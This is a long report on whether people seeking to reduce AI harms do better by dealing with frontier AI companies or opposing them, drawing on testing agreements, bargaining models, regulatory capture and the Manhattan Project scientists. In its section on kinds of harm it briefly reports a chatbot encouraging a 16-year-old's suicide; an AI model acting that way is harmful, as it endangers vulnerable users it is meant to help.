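# Making deals with AI companies or opposing them: which reduces harm more?

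## What counts as dealing with an AI company, and what counts as opposing it?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, general-purpose systems that write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best known of these "frontier AI companies" are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people, including some who run these companies, think the technology already does harm or could do much worse. In its share prospectus, which leaked in September 2026, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

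People who want to reduce the harm disagree about how to treat AI companies. An inside strategy means working in AI companies and governments, advising them or negotiating with them. An outside strategy means pressuring them without cooperating, through protests, lawsuits, boycotts, elections or campaigns for bans. Much inside work consists of making deals, in which a company or government accepts a limit or grants access in exchange for something such as support, silence, legitimacy or lighter rules. Both strategies need leverage, the ability to make the other side worse off if it refuses or better off if it agrees.

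### The parties

Each frontier company employs safety staff, who study how its models go wrong and try to prevent it. Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, are separate organisations that test a company's models or inspect its safety practices. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first "embedded assessors".

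Governments have several roles. State testing institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute, examine models. Defence departments and intelligence services are customers. Legislators write the rules, which in the United States come from state legislatures as well as Congress.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, campaigns for the public and politicians to take the danger of superintelligent AI seriously, and pays popular video makers to help. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. PauseAI and Stop AI organise protests. The "AI populists" care more about who holds power over AI than about what it might become. *The AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI by Kate Gage, who runs the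 Higher Ground Institute, describes them as the one faction that starts from the question "who has power?" The industry campaigns too. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that backs pro-AI candidates, had disclosed $75.8 million by Gage's count, including $25 million from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna.

There are more than two camps, as McQue (2026) pointed out in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR. "Inside" and "outside" describe methods, and people with quite different fears use the same methods.

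### Four kinds of deal

In an employment deal, a researcher gives a company skilled work and some credibility, and gets a salary, access to its models and a chance to influence its decisions. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that many safety-minded recruits believe the companies they join are in a race unacceptably likely to end in human disempowerment, and urges them to say so publicly. One company employee replied that speaking out would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce the speaker's influence inside the company. Silence can therefore be part of the deal even when the contract doesn't require it.

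In a testing deal, a company gives an evaluator or a government institute access to its models and internal information, and gets expert findings and some public trust in return. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week arrangement starting in December 2026. Transluce's staff may examine a few models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the raw reasoning the models write before answering. OpenAI covers computing costs but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, decides on any request for further access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI turned down. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

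Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the whole programme was far narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Anthropic calls what it gives METR "employee-like." Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it wants evaluators because it cannot publish some safety-relevant information that would help malicious actors or commercial rivals, but an outsider can examine that information and report a conclusion. Readers of such a report have to take much of it on trust. METR could share its main conclusions about risk from its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed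 that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Governments also make testing deals with AI companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let it evaluate models before public release. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI had announced similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

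In bargaining over laws, legislators offer a company lighter or more predictable rules in exchange for its support, or at least an end to its opposition. Advocates may also give up a strong clause to get a weaker one passed. In the United States, the industry has much to gain from federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Sometimes the parties settle for a voluntary commitment, a company's public promise that no law enforces. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Basu reported that the president's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

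In a government contract, an agency pays a company to use its models. The company may also try to keep some say over how the agency uses them, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute over this in 2026. States can offer more than money. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists subsidies, shelter from antitrust law and priority access to chips and energy among the ways governments strengthen AI companies, and surveillance, cyber tools and autonomous weapons among the ways the companies strengthen governments. People who want to reduce harm are rarely parties to these contracts, but they may be employees who can object to them or officials who can set conditions.

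### Four kinds of opposition

Opponents don't exchange anything with the company, at least at first, but somebody still pays and somebody still hopes to gain.

Protesters give up time and comfort to draw public attention that the company would rather avoid. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025 because he thought a short PauseAI demonstration had been too easy to ignore. He told the AI publication Transformer that the way to put pressure on a company is "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

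A plaintiff who sues an AI company spends money and years of effort for a chance at damages or a court order, and the company bears legal costs and uncertainty even if it wins. The New York Times's case against OpenAI is an example, and it shows that a plaintiff can constrain an AI company without any interest in AI safety.

Electoral and legislative campaigns raise money and labour from supporters and help friendly candidates, in the hope of passing laws the industry has not agreed to. The lack of industry consent separates them from bargaining. For example, a campaigner for a ban on superintelligent AI may talk to legislators every day without asking what OpenAI would accept.

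Workers and customers can also refuse to work for an AI company or buy from it. They give up wages or a useful product, and the company loses labour or revenue. Hollywood writers struck over AI clauses, although they struck against film studios rather than the makers of the models. A strike usually ends in a contract, so refusing can be a first step toward a deal.

### Matters of degree

The French Center for AI Safety, CeSIA, does both kinds of work. It started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal, but about 70% of its work is invisible to outsiders, such as private memos and letters to a single policymaker, according to a co-founder's account in *The invisible side of AI governance*. The public work also helps with the private work. CeSIA commissioned a poll that found nine-to-one support in France for red lines on AI, and its staff cite it to assure political advisers that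 they can back a measure without risk.

The co-founder calls the range from insider to outsider "a spectrum". Employees of a government testing institute sit near the insider end. Organisations that speak to institutions and seldom to the public come next, and open campaigners for a particular policy are at the far end. This ordering is rough, because groups with access are not always secretive. ControlAI, for example, uses an insider's method when it briefs a member of parliament, but it does so fairly visibly and in support of an outsider's demand.

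AI companies also blur the line between dealing and opposition when they fund campaigns for limits on AI. By Gage's count, the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, a group that runs such campaigns, was Anthropic, which gave it $20 million. Someone who joins the group's campaigns is therefore using money from one part of the industry to oppose another.

A rough test for hard cases is whether the company can end the arrangement. By this test, Transluce is dealing with OpenAI, because OpenAI can refuse its next request for access, while the hunger striker outside Google DeepMind's office was opposing the company, because Google DeepMind could not refuse the protest.

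### How AI safety began on the inside

For most of its history, the AI safety movement hardly opposed the AI companies, and to some degree it created them. Safety was a stated reason for founding OpenAI. Researchers who thought OpenAI was too careless left to found Anthropic, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg is on record as being motivated largely by concern about safety. Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Five of them thought it was probably bad that the three companies existed. One of the 17, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

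The oil comparison dates back to at least 2022. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay published that year on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagined a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace staff all went to the same parties. It said AI already worked like this, with two of the biggest safety teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI.

The movement stayed close to the companies partly because the people who feared AI were often the people who knew how to build it, and for years many of them saw the danger as a technical problem that governments could not help with. Three of McLean's interviewees considered this neglect of policy and public opinion a mistake. Three complained that the movement was too cosy with the companies, a worry about capture, in which people who should check an industry come to serve its interests. The sample is small and McLean doesn't claim that it is representative, but it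 shows that some insiders doubted the inside strategy just as alternatives appeared.

That moment came in 2023, when an open letter in March asked for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Elon Musk signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted. Protest groups were small but grew over the next two years. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI's American branch, said its demonstrations were often tiny because the people who really understood the issue "tend to not like protesting", as quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. By 2025 a handful of activists in California, Britain and India had gone on hunger strike.

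Larger numbers of opponents have since come from outside the movement. The writer Jasmine Sun, whom Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, follows the AI populists. In the United States, they have expressed their anger mostly through protests and votes against data centres, the buildings that house the computers that run AI.

### Which harm, and compared with what?

A resident who objects to a data centre and a researcher who fears human extinction may both say they want safer AI. Gage notes that "safety" can mean extinction risk to one faction, discrimination to another and child protection to a third. This report therefore distinguishes four kinds of harm. Misuse is harm that people do with a model, such as a cyberattack. Loss of control is harm from a model that its operators cannot stop from pursuing goals they did not intend. Concentration of power means that a few companies or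 officials become able to override everyone else. Present harms affect workers and users now, such as lost jobs or a chatbot that makes a mental health crisis worse. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reported that Matthew and Maria Raine told Congress in September 2025 about their 16-year-old son Adam, who had killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to.

These worries already divided people in 2023, when the essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* described one camp concerned with far-future risks and another alarmed by chatbots and faked videos.

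The distinction matters because a deal can reduce one harm and worsen another. Suppose a company agrees to let a security agency test how useful its models are to hackers. This may well reduce misuse, but if the agency then comes to depend on the company and the government shields the company from competitors, power becomes more concentrated. Withholding the most capable models from the public similarly hinders criminals but leaves the models with the few firms that own them. Opposition has the same problem. A ban on new data centres can spare residents higher electricity bills, but it blocks jobs that construction unions want and does not by itself change how a model behaves.

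The comparison between the strategies is then a comparison of expected harms, where each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

*harm reduced = expected harm without the strategy − expected harm with it*

The first term is the hard one to estimate because nobody observes it. If a safety researcher turns down a job at Anthropic, the company will probably hire someone else, so the good done by accepting is the difference between what the two people would achieve in the job, minus what the researcher would have achieved elsewhere. A testing agreement deserves credit only for problems that the company's own tests would have missed or that the company would have ignored, and any undeserved trust the company gains counts against the agreement. A protest that wins no concession may still have made an official more willing to meet a moderate adviser.

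This last possibility makes it hard to judge the strategies separately. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, CeSIA's co-founder credits several policy results to insiders, but reports a colleague's objection that pressure from outsiders may have created the conditions for all of them. The co-founder partly agrees, saying that press coverage had made many of the opportunities easier to get, but that someone still had to act on them.

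## Why might one strategy work better than the other?

Arguments for making deals with AI companies usually start from the fact that the companies have the models and the people who understand them, while arguments for opposing them usually start from how closeness to the companies affects people. Both kinds of argument are older than AI, and economists and political scientists have tested parts of them in other industries.

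### What cooperation is supposed to buy

Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model without permission, and officials who write rules for AI are aware that they know less than the companies do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on technology regulation, describes how policymakers then turn for expertise to large companies with a stake in the outcome. The paper lists rapid innovation, a gap in knowledge and concentrated resources as conditions that make an industry prone to regulatory capture, and AI meets all three. When an adviser depends on a company for facts, the company chooses which ones to provide.

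Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this worry. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The researchers concluded that public comments alone give industry little chance to overwhelm regulators with technical material.

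That is good news for outsiders, who can apparently supply evidence without anyone's permission. But the test is narrow because Tran and colleagues studied the formal record and not private meetings. Citable sources also seldom cover how a frontier company's unreleased model behaves, which is what the company knows best. Earlier research they review also found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have outsized influence on final rules.

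Cooperation also gives safety researchers something to work on. Scott Alexander's fossil fuel comparison opens his Astral Codex Ten essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), but most of the rest defends cooperation. He argued that the companies paid for good safety teams and gave them the latest models, and that an open break might end that. The movement might also lose the trust of AI researchers in general, who were then neutral or mildly friendly towards safety work. Safety teams have to recruit from these researchers, and Alexander feared they would come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

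Campaigning to change a company's practice can also be faster than lobbying the government, because a company can decide to change on its own, while a bill may take years and still fail. David Baron of Stanford University, who studies how campaigners bargain with firms, calls this approach "private politics". Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, quote a former head of Greenpeace who complained that lobbying government "takes forever and can easily be counter-lobbied by corporations".

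But the quickest result they describe came from a threat. The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), which had already made Home Depot phase out wood from old-growth forests, prepared advertisements against Home Depot's rival Lowe's. Lowe's agreed to RAN's demands before any of the advertisements ran. Speed is a reason to go to the company first, but it doesn't settle whether to go as a partner or an opponent.

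### The empty seat

Alexander's main argument was that if the leading AI companies slowed down, firms that cared less about safety would overtake them. He wrote that a campaign of shame "would disproportionately harm the companies most capable of feeling shame", which in 2022 he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

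He said that he had made the dates up and that the real gap might be thirty years, long enough to transform safety research. The argument for leaving the leading company alone therefore depends on how much delay opposition would cause and how much more careful that company is than the one behind it. It holds only if the delay is short and the difference in care is large. Nobody has a good estimate of either.

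Baron and Diermeier's mathematical model supports the first half of Alexander's reasoning. In it, campaigners prefer targets that are likely to give in, and they make bigger demands and heavier threats when a target is more likely to do so. RAN picked Ford over General Motors for its climate campaign, although General Motors had been more hostile to climate measures. Ford's single main brand was easier to damage, and its chairman, Bill Ford, seemed sympathetic.

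However, the harm may not be limited to the sympathetic firm. A firm that concedes takes on a cost its rivals don't have, so it wants them to concede too. When Citigroup gave in to RAN over loans for environmentally damaging projects, its chief executive offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, RAN's next targets, and urge them to do the same. An AI company under pressure might likewise lobby for rules that bind every company. Getting such rules to bind a Chinese competitor would be harder, and Alexander considered China the biggest problem. He thought an agreement with China sounded really hard to reach, but when AI policy researchers asked him if it was harder than making superintelligent AI safe, he granted that they had a point.

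On the whole, Alexander found the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim". Critics inside the movement have answered that people who won't annoy a company for fear of losing its friendship have already conceded that the company holds the power. Alexander was also writing before ChatGPT made AI a public issue, when a campaign against the companies could have drawn on few people outside the field.

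Some people in the movement propose that a safety-minded company should shut down and announce that powerful AI could end the human race, that it does not know how to make the technology safe, and that it refuses to be responsible for the result. This warning would be harder to discount than one from a company that keeps building, because the company would have just given up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Several companies have also hinted that they would slow down if their competitors did, and a shutdown would show them that one company was willing to go first.

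Supporters of shutting down an AI company claim only that it beats racing ahead with a little safety research on the side. They don't expect a shutdown to produce good laws or a treaty by itself. Critics object that the company's safety research would end too. Supporters reply that a lot of this research can be done on existing models, and that the company could instead spend all its remaining money on safety and international coordination. Sceptics think the public would see a failing business with an elaborate excuse. The strength of the signal is a guess, and a company can send it only once.

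### Leaving, speaking up and keeping quiet

A shutdown is an extreme case of what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that people who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a government can leave (exit) or stay and press for improvement (voice). Loyalty is what makes some of them stay and complain when they could leave. Exit can weaken voice because the people who leave may be the ones who would have complained most. If the most dissatisfied parents move their children to private schools, the officials who run the public ones will hear fewer complaints, and may welcome that. The same could happen at an AI company whose worried researchers resign one by one.

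In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa recounts the political theorist Brian Barry's objection that people decide separately whether to leave and whether to speak up, so they can do both or neither. At AI companies, some researchers resign and publish their reasons, which combines exit and voice, while others stay and keep quiet, which uses neither.

Later theorists who formalized Hirschman's idea concluded that complaints work only when the complainer could easily leave and leaving would hurt the other side. One of their examples is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low without the family having to ask, because it could have moved its money abroad. By this logic, a researcher has influence over an AI company if they have rare skills and an offer from a competitor, but hardly any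 if the company can easily replace them.

Schoppa thinks the models leave out how people come to organise. People who cannot escape a bad policy have the strongest reason to act together against it. He expects leaders to respond when leaving is easy or impossible, but less so when it is possible but difficult. Most of the public has no way out of AI, since even a customer who cancels a chatbot subscription can't opt out of the labour market that chatbots have changed. On Schoppa's account, that is a reason to expect collective pressure from the public, while a well-paid employee who could leave, but only with some sacrifice, may be in the worst position to exert any.

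James Thomson worked with many such people as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, an article for The Atlantic, Thomson (1968) asked what had become of the officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Some had been replaced by "can-do guys", but others were still there, and he called what happened to them the "domestication of dissenters". The doubters wanted to stay and their colleagues wanted a clear conscience, so the colleagues made them feel welcome to dissent.

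George Ball, an undersecretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate. As the war escalated, the others periodically asked Ball to give his views, heard him out and carried on as before. Thomson had heard that President Johnson greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's own superior called him a "favorite dove", which Thomson admitted he had liked.

He named a related danger the "effectiveness" trap. An official's influence depends mainly on a reputation for being effective, and fighting the most powerful people in the administration damages that reputation. So the official gives way on this issue to keep influence over later ones. The same reasoning rules out resignation, since someone who leaves loses even a small chance of preventing something bad. Each decision to stay silent can be sensible by itself, but the official never reaches an issue that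 seems worth the risk of speaking up.

The White House also used its doubters to soothe critics of the war, since they were the people best able to do it. One of Thomson's colleagues, an expert who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his time on public relations. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought to put a question mark after the title but lost. Safety researchers at AI companies could similarly end up spending much of their time reassuring journalists and legislators about their employer.

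Thomson witnessed one disaster and wrote about it because it was a disaster. When a quiet objector stops a bad policy, there is no disaster to write about. Thomson also conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. This is the empty-seat argument, which Thomson had every reason to dislike. His account also suggests how insiders can check their own influence. Ball was allowed to object as often as he liked, so the number of objections doesn't measure influence. The number of decisions that changed afterwards is a better measure.

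### Who ends up owning the rules

Capture can happen to a whole agency as well as to a person. The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory in 1971. As ProMarket (2021) explains it, a few firms with a lot at stake can easily act together to lobby, fund election campaigns and offer jobs to retiring politicians. Consumers lose because they are uninformed and unorganised. Stigler concluded that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His theory fitted American aviation well. A federal board decided which airlines could fly between states, and those flights cost far more per mile than flights within a single state, which the board didn't control.

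Stigler's theory predicts rules that suit frontier AI companies, because the companies are few and rich while the people their models might harm include nearly everyone. His critics think he went too far. Even a ProMarket contributor who admires his article lists five core weaknesses in it, the first being that Stigler "overclaims".

Sam Peltzman, who helped develop the theory, prefers a milder version in which a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). American drug companies, for example, must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs drove many small banks out of business. An expensive testing requirement for AI could likewise entrench large firms such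 as OpenAI.

Susan Dudley, in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), adds that groups other than businesses can also capture regulators. In 2014 a segment by the comedian John Oliver prompted almost 80,000 nearly identical comments to the US communications regulator, which then reclassified broadband as a more heavily regulated service. Dudley also describes how Congress, presidents and the courts dismantled the old airline and trucking rules, so an industry can lose its hold on its regulator.

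According to Dudley, firms that can no longer prevent a law try to shape it, and this may matter more for AI. In 2009 car makers joined President Obama in endorsing tighter fuel-economy standards, which headed off a variety of state rules. AI companies want federal preemption for the same reason. The fuel standards did get tighter, though, which is a fair point in favour of deals.

Alexander said that rules allowing only three big companies to research human-level AI, and making them do it slowly and carefully, would please both the companies and the safety movement. He disliked the idea but said he would accept it. People who mainly fear concentration of power would have less reason to accept it.

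The usual remedy for capture is independent experts and public attention. The Stanford economist Anat Admati argues in the same ProMarket collection that bad rules survive when the public isn't paying attention, and that experts without conflicts of interest should speak up. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, she and Martin Hellwig campaigned for stricter banking rules and wrote a well-received book, *The Bankers' New Clothes*, but by her own account their efforts had limited effect. They had independence and good arguments but could not penalize banks for ignoring them. Baron's *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001) instead attributes an activist's influence to the possibility that the public will support the cause.

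### Restraint as a way to avoid a law

The threat of a law can change what companies do even if the law never passes. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model consumers deciding whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes time and money, so they do it only if the law would benefit them by more than that. Firms can prevent a campaign by restraining themselves just enough that the remaining benefit isn't worth the effort. Suppose a pollution law would be worth 100 to a town's residents and campaigning for it would cost them 30. If a factory voluntarily cuts pollution by enough to give them 71, the law would add only 29, so they have no reason to campaign.

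Maxwell and colleagues found evidence in American data on toxic chemicals that the threat of regulation can lead firms to pollute less. Firms released less where membership in conservation groups rose, which increased that threat. This required neither negotiations with the firms nor a new law. Similarly, an AI company's voluntary commitments may be partly due to pressure from people who have never spoken to the company.

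The residents in that model work out exactly what they are getting, but real people may settle for less. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The White House Accord, with its six signatories, comes close to that level of participation. These results may not carry over to AI, but they give campaigners a reason to be wary of applauding an industry-wide promise before they know what is in it.

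### The price of a concession

Baron and Diermeier describe a campaign as an offer with three parts: a demand, a reward if the firm agrees and a harm if it refuses. The firm concedes only if

*profit after conceding + reward ≥ present profit − harm*

A firm will concede only if conceding costs it no more than the reward and the harm it avoids combined. The reward might be public praise or a seal of approval. Campaigners mostly rely on the threat of harm, partly because rewards are expensive to provide (someone has to keep checking that the firm still deserves its seal). Baron and Diermeier remark that a campaign resembles extortion, since the firm ends up worse off whether or not it concedes.

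A deal can weaken campaigners' position in later bargaining. In an invented example, a company sees a 30% chance that a campaign will cost it $10 billion, perhaps by winning a strict law. Its expected loss is $3 billion, so it will concede up to that much to end the threat. The campaigners accept and stop campaigning, then lose volunteers and donors. When they return with a second demand, the company sees only a 10% chance of the same loss, so it will concede at most $1 billion. If it had foreseen that a 10% threat would remain, it would have conceded no more than $2 billion the first time.

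These sums limit what the company will spend, but even a small expense may prevent a lot of harm. Letting an evaluator examine a model, for example, may cost very little and uncover a serious fault. Campaigners do best to ask for whatever prevents the most harm per dollar the company spends.

Should they accept? Count a complete victory as 100 units of harm prevented. If the campaigners refuse the deal they have a 30% chance of victory, worth 30 units. If they accept a deal that prevents *D* units, they keep those units and have a 10% chance of winning the rest:

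*value of accepting = D + 0.1 × (100 − D)*

This is more than 30 when *D* is above about 22, so a deal that delivers a quarter of what they want is worth taking, even though it cuts their chance of getting more by two thirds. If there is an even chance that the company will break the deal and deliver nothing, *D* must be above about 44. Campaigners whose support is about to fade anyway should accept much less, and those who can stay just as strong after a deal should accept any real concession.

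Financially, a company has reason to keep a promise only while breaking it would cost more than keeping it. The expected cost of breaking it is the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone notices and imposes it. Suppose the company in the example has promised safety tests that will cost it $2 billion in delays. As long as the campaigners could revive their original $3 billion threat, the company does the tests. Once the threat has shrunk to $1 billion, the company saves $1 billion by skipping them, so going quiet weakens the campaigners' existing deal as well as their next one.

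Campaigners can protect themselves by getting the concession up front, by writing penalties into a contract or law, or by keeping their organisation ready to fight. Staying ready to fight works only if the threat is credible, meaning that the company believes it will be penalised if it breaks its promise. RAN campaigned against two Mitsubishi companies for eight years, although it was clear early on that they were unlikely to change much. Persisting still had a use, because RAN's next target could see that it did not give up.

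Campaigners have to keep their word too. In one version of Baron and Diermeier's model, a firm that improves before anyone targets it can avoid a campaign with less than half the change that the campaign would demand. It will do so only if it trusts the campaigners to leave it alone afterwards. If they would treat the improvement as the starting point for a new demand, the firm does better to wait. Even a trustworthy group can't make promises for other groups, which may still target the firm.

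Confrontational groups can also help cooperative ones win concessions. Baron (2012) distinguished confrontational activists, who threaten firms, from cooperative ones, who offer expertise. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) included both in one model and calibrated it with an online experiment. Working with a cooperative group partly shields a firm from confrontational ones, so the more a firm fears confrontation, the more it will concede to the cooperative group. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, the help or harm that a movement's most extreme members do to its moderates.

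Walmart started working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005 and gained expertise, a better reputation and some protection from harsher critics. One group can also both cooperate with companies and campaign against them, though Baron and colleagues see no clear advantage in doing so. The animal rights group PETA worked with McDonald's for nine years, then ended the truce in 2009 over how the company's suppliers slaughtered chickens and launched a campaign called "McCruelty".

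An agreement with one group doesn't protect an AI company from protests by another. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, for example, doesn't stop PauseAI from demonstrating outside OpenAI's offices. Fear of protests makes such an agreement more attractive to a company only to the extent that the company expects it to win over people who might otherwise join the protests.

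## What did insiders and outsiders achieve with nuclear weapons and other security technologies?

People who campaign against a company can hope that the government will take their side. They have less reason to hope for this when the government wants the technology for itself, as the United States did with nuclear weapons, biological weapons and control over encryption. Anyone who wanted to limit these technologies had to persuade institutions that could prosecute them or classify their arguments.

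AI is coming to resemble these cases as governments adopt it for defence and intelligence, but two differences affect bargaining. Private companies built AI and sell it to the public, and it depends on large data centres that anyone can see and object to. The atomic bomb also needed huge factories, but many of their workers didn't know what they were making.

### Objecting through official channels

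Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, America's secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work continued, and the government planned to use the bomb against Japan. On 2 June the physicist Arthur Compton briefed staff at the project's Chicago laboratory on the government's thinking, and his briefing led to a flurry of activity there, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

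Nine days later, a committee of seven Chicago scientists finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret report that proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of representatives of other countries. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control nuclear weapons. They expected that without an agreement, an arms race would begin by the morning after the bomb was revealed, and other countries would catch up with the United States in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

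The government listened to four more senior scientists: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that was developing the bomb. In *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". After giving this advice on a military question, they added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems.

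Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped start the American project, then tried to reach the president. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues signed it. The physicist Edward Teller meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed to have listened.

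General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces its route from Szilard to Compton, then to an army officer and finally to Groves, who did not send it on until August. An assistant to the secretary of war filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Groves also looked for evidence to punish Szilard. He found none, but few junior signers could continue in weapons work after the war, and many could not get security clearances. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, describes archived lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and thinks officials used them for retaliation.

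Even a petition that reached Truman might have changed nothing, since the government's plans were well advanced. The objectors also had no way to penalise anyone for ignoring them, because they could not tell the public that the bomb existed. Secrecy continued to protect the decision after the war. Wellerstein (2012) found in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that army censors removed purely political passages before letting the scientists publish their report in 1946. In one censored sentence, the scientists feared that other countries would come to see the United States as a new Germany.

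Managers at an AI company can also ignore an internal petition, and confidentiality agreements can discourage the signers from publishing it. But AI researchers can resign, explain their general reasons in public and work for a competitor. The Chicago scientists would have risked prosecution for explaining their reasons in public, and the bomb project had no American competitor for them to join.

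### Lobbying in the open

Within months, many of the same scientists beat the army. In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have set up a powerful atomic energy commission that military officers could join and even run. Under the bill, scientists could also have gone to prison for breaking secrecy rules. Atomic Archive notes that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not. The chairman of the House committee allowed one day of hearings, at which supporters of the bill testified.

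The bomb was now public knowledge, so the scientists could explain what they objected to. The laboratories coordinated by telephone and telegram, and sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week, according to Daniel Garisto's article for the American Physical Society. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. The scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. Trade unionists, farmers and the League of Women Voters supported them.

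The committee chairman granted a second day of hearings, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and put nuclear weapons under a civilian commission. In the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz credits the scientists' testimony and the public outcry for Truman's change of mind. But she also mentions that an insider, Truman's assistant John Snyder, gave him a critical analysis of the first bill.

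This victory came with serious setbacks for the scientists. In February 1946 Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which badly damaged the campaign against secrecy (Wellerstein 2013, *Liminal 1946*). Congress then gave the military an official role beside the civilian commission, required FBI checks and created "restricted data", a new legal category of atomic secrets. The maximum penalty for betraying these secrets was death, whereas the bill the scientists had defeated would have imposed at most five or ten years in prison (accounts differ).

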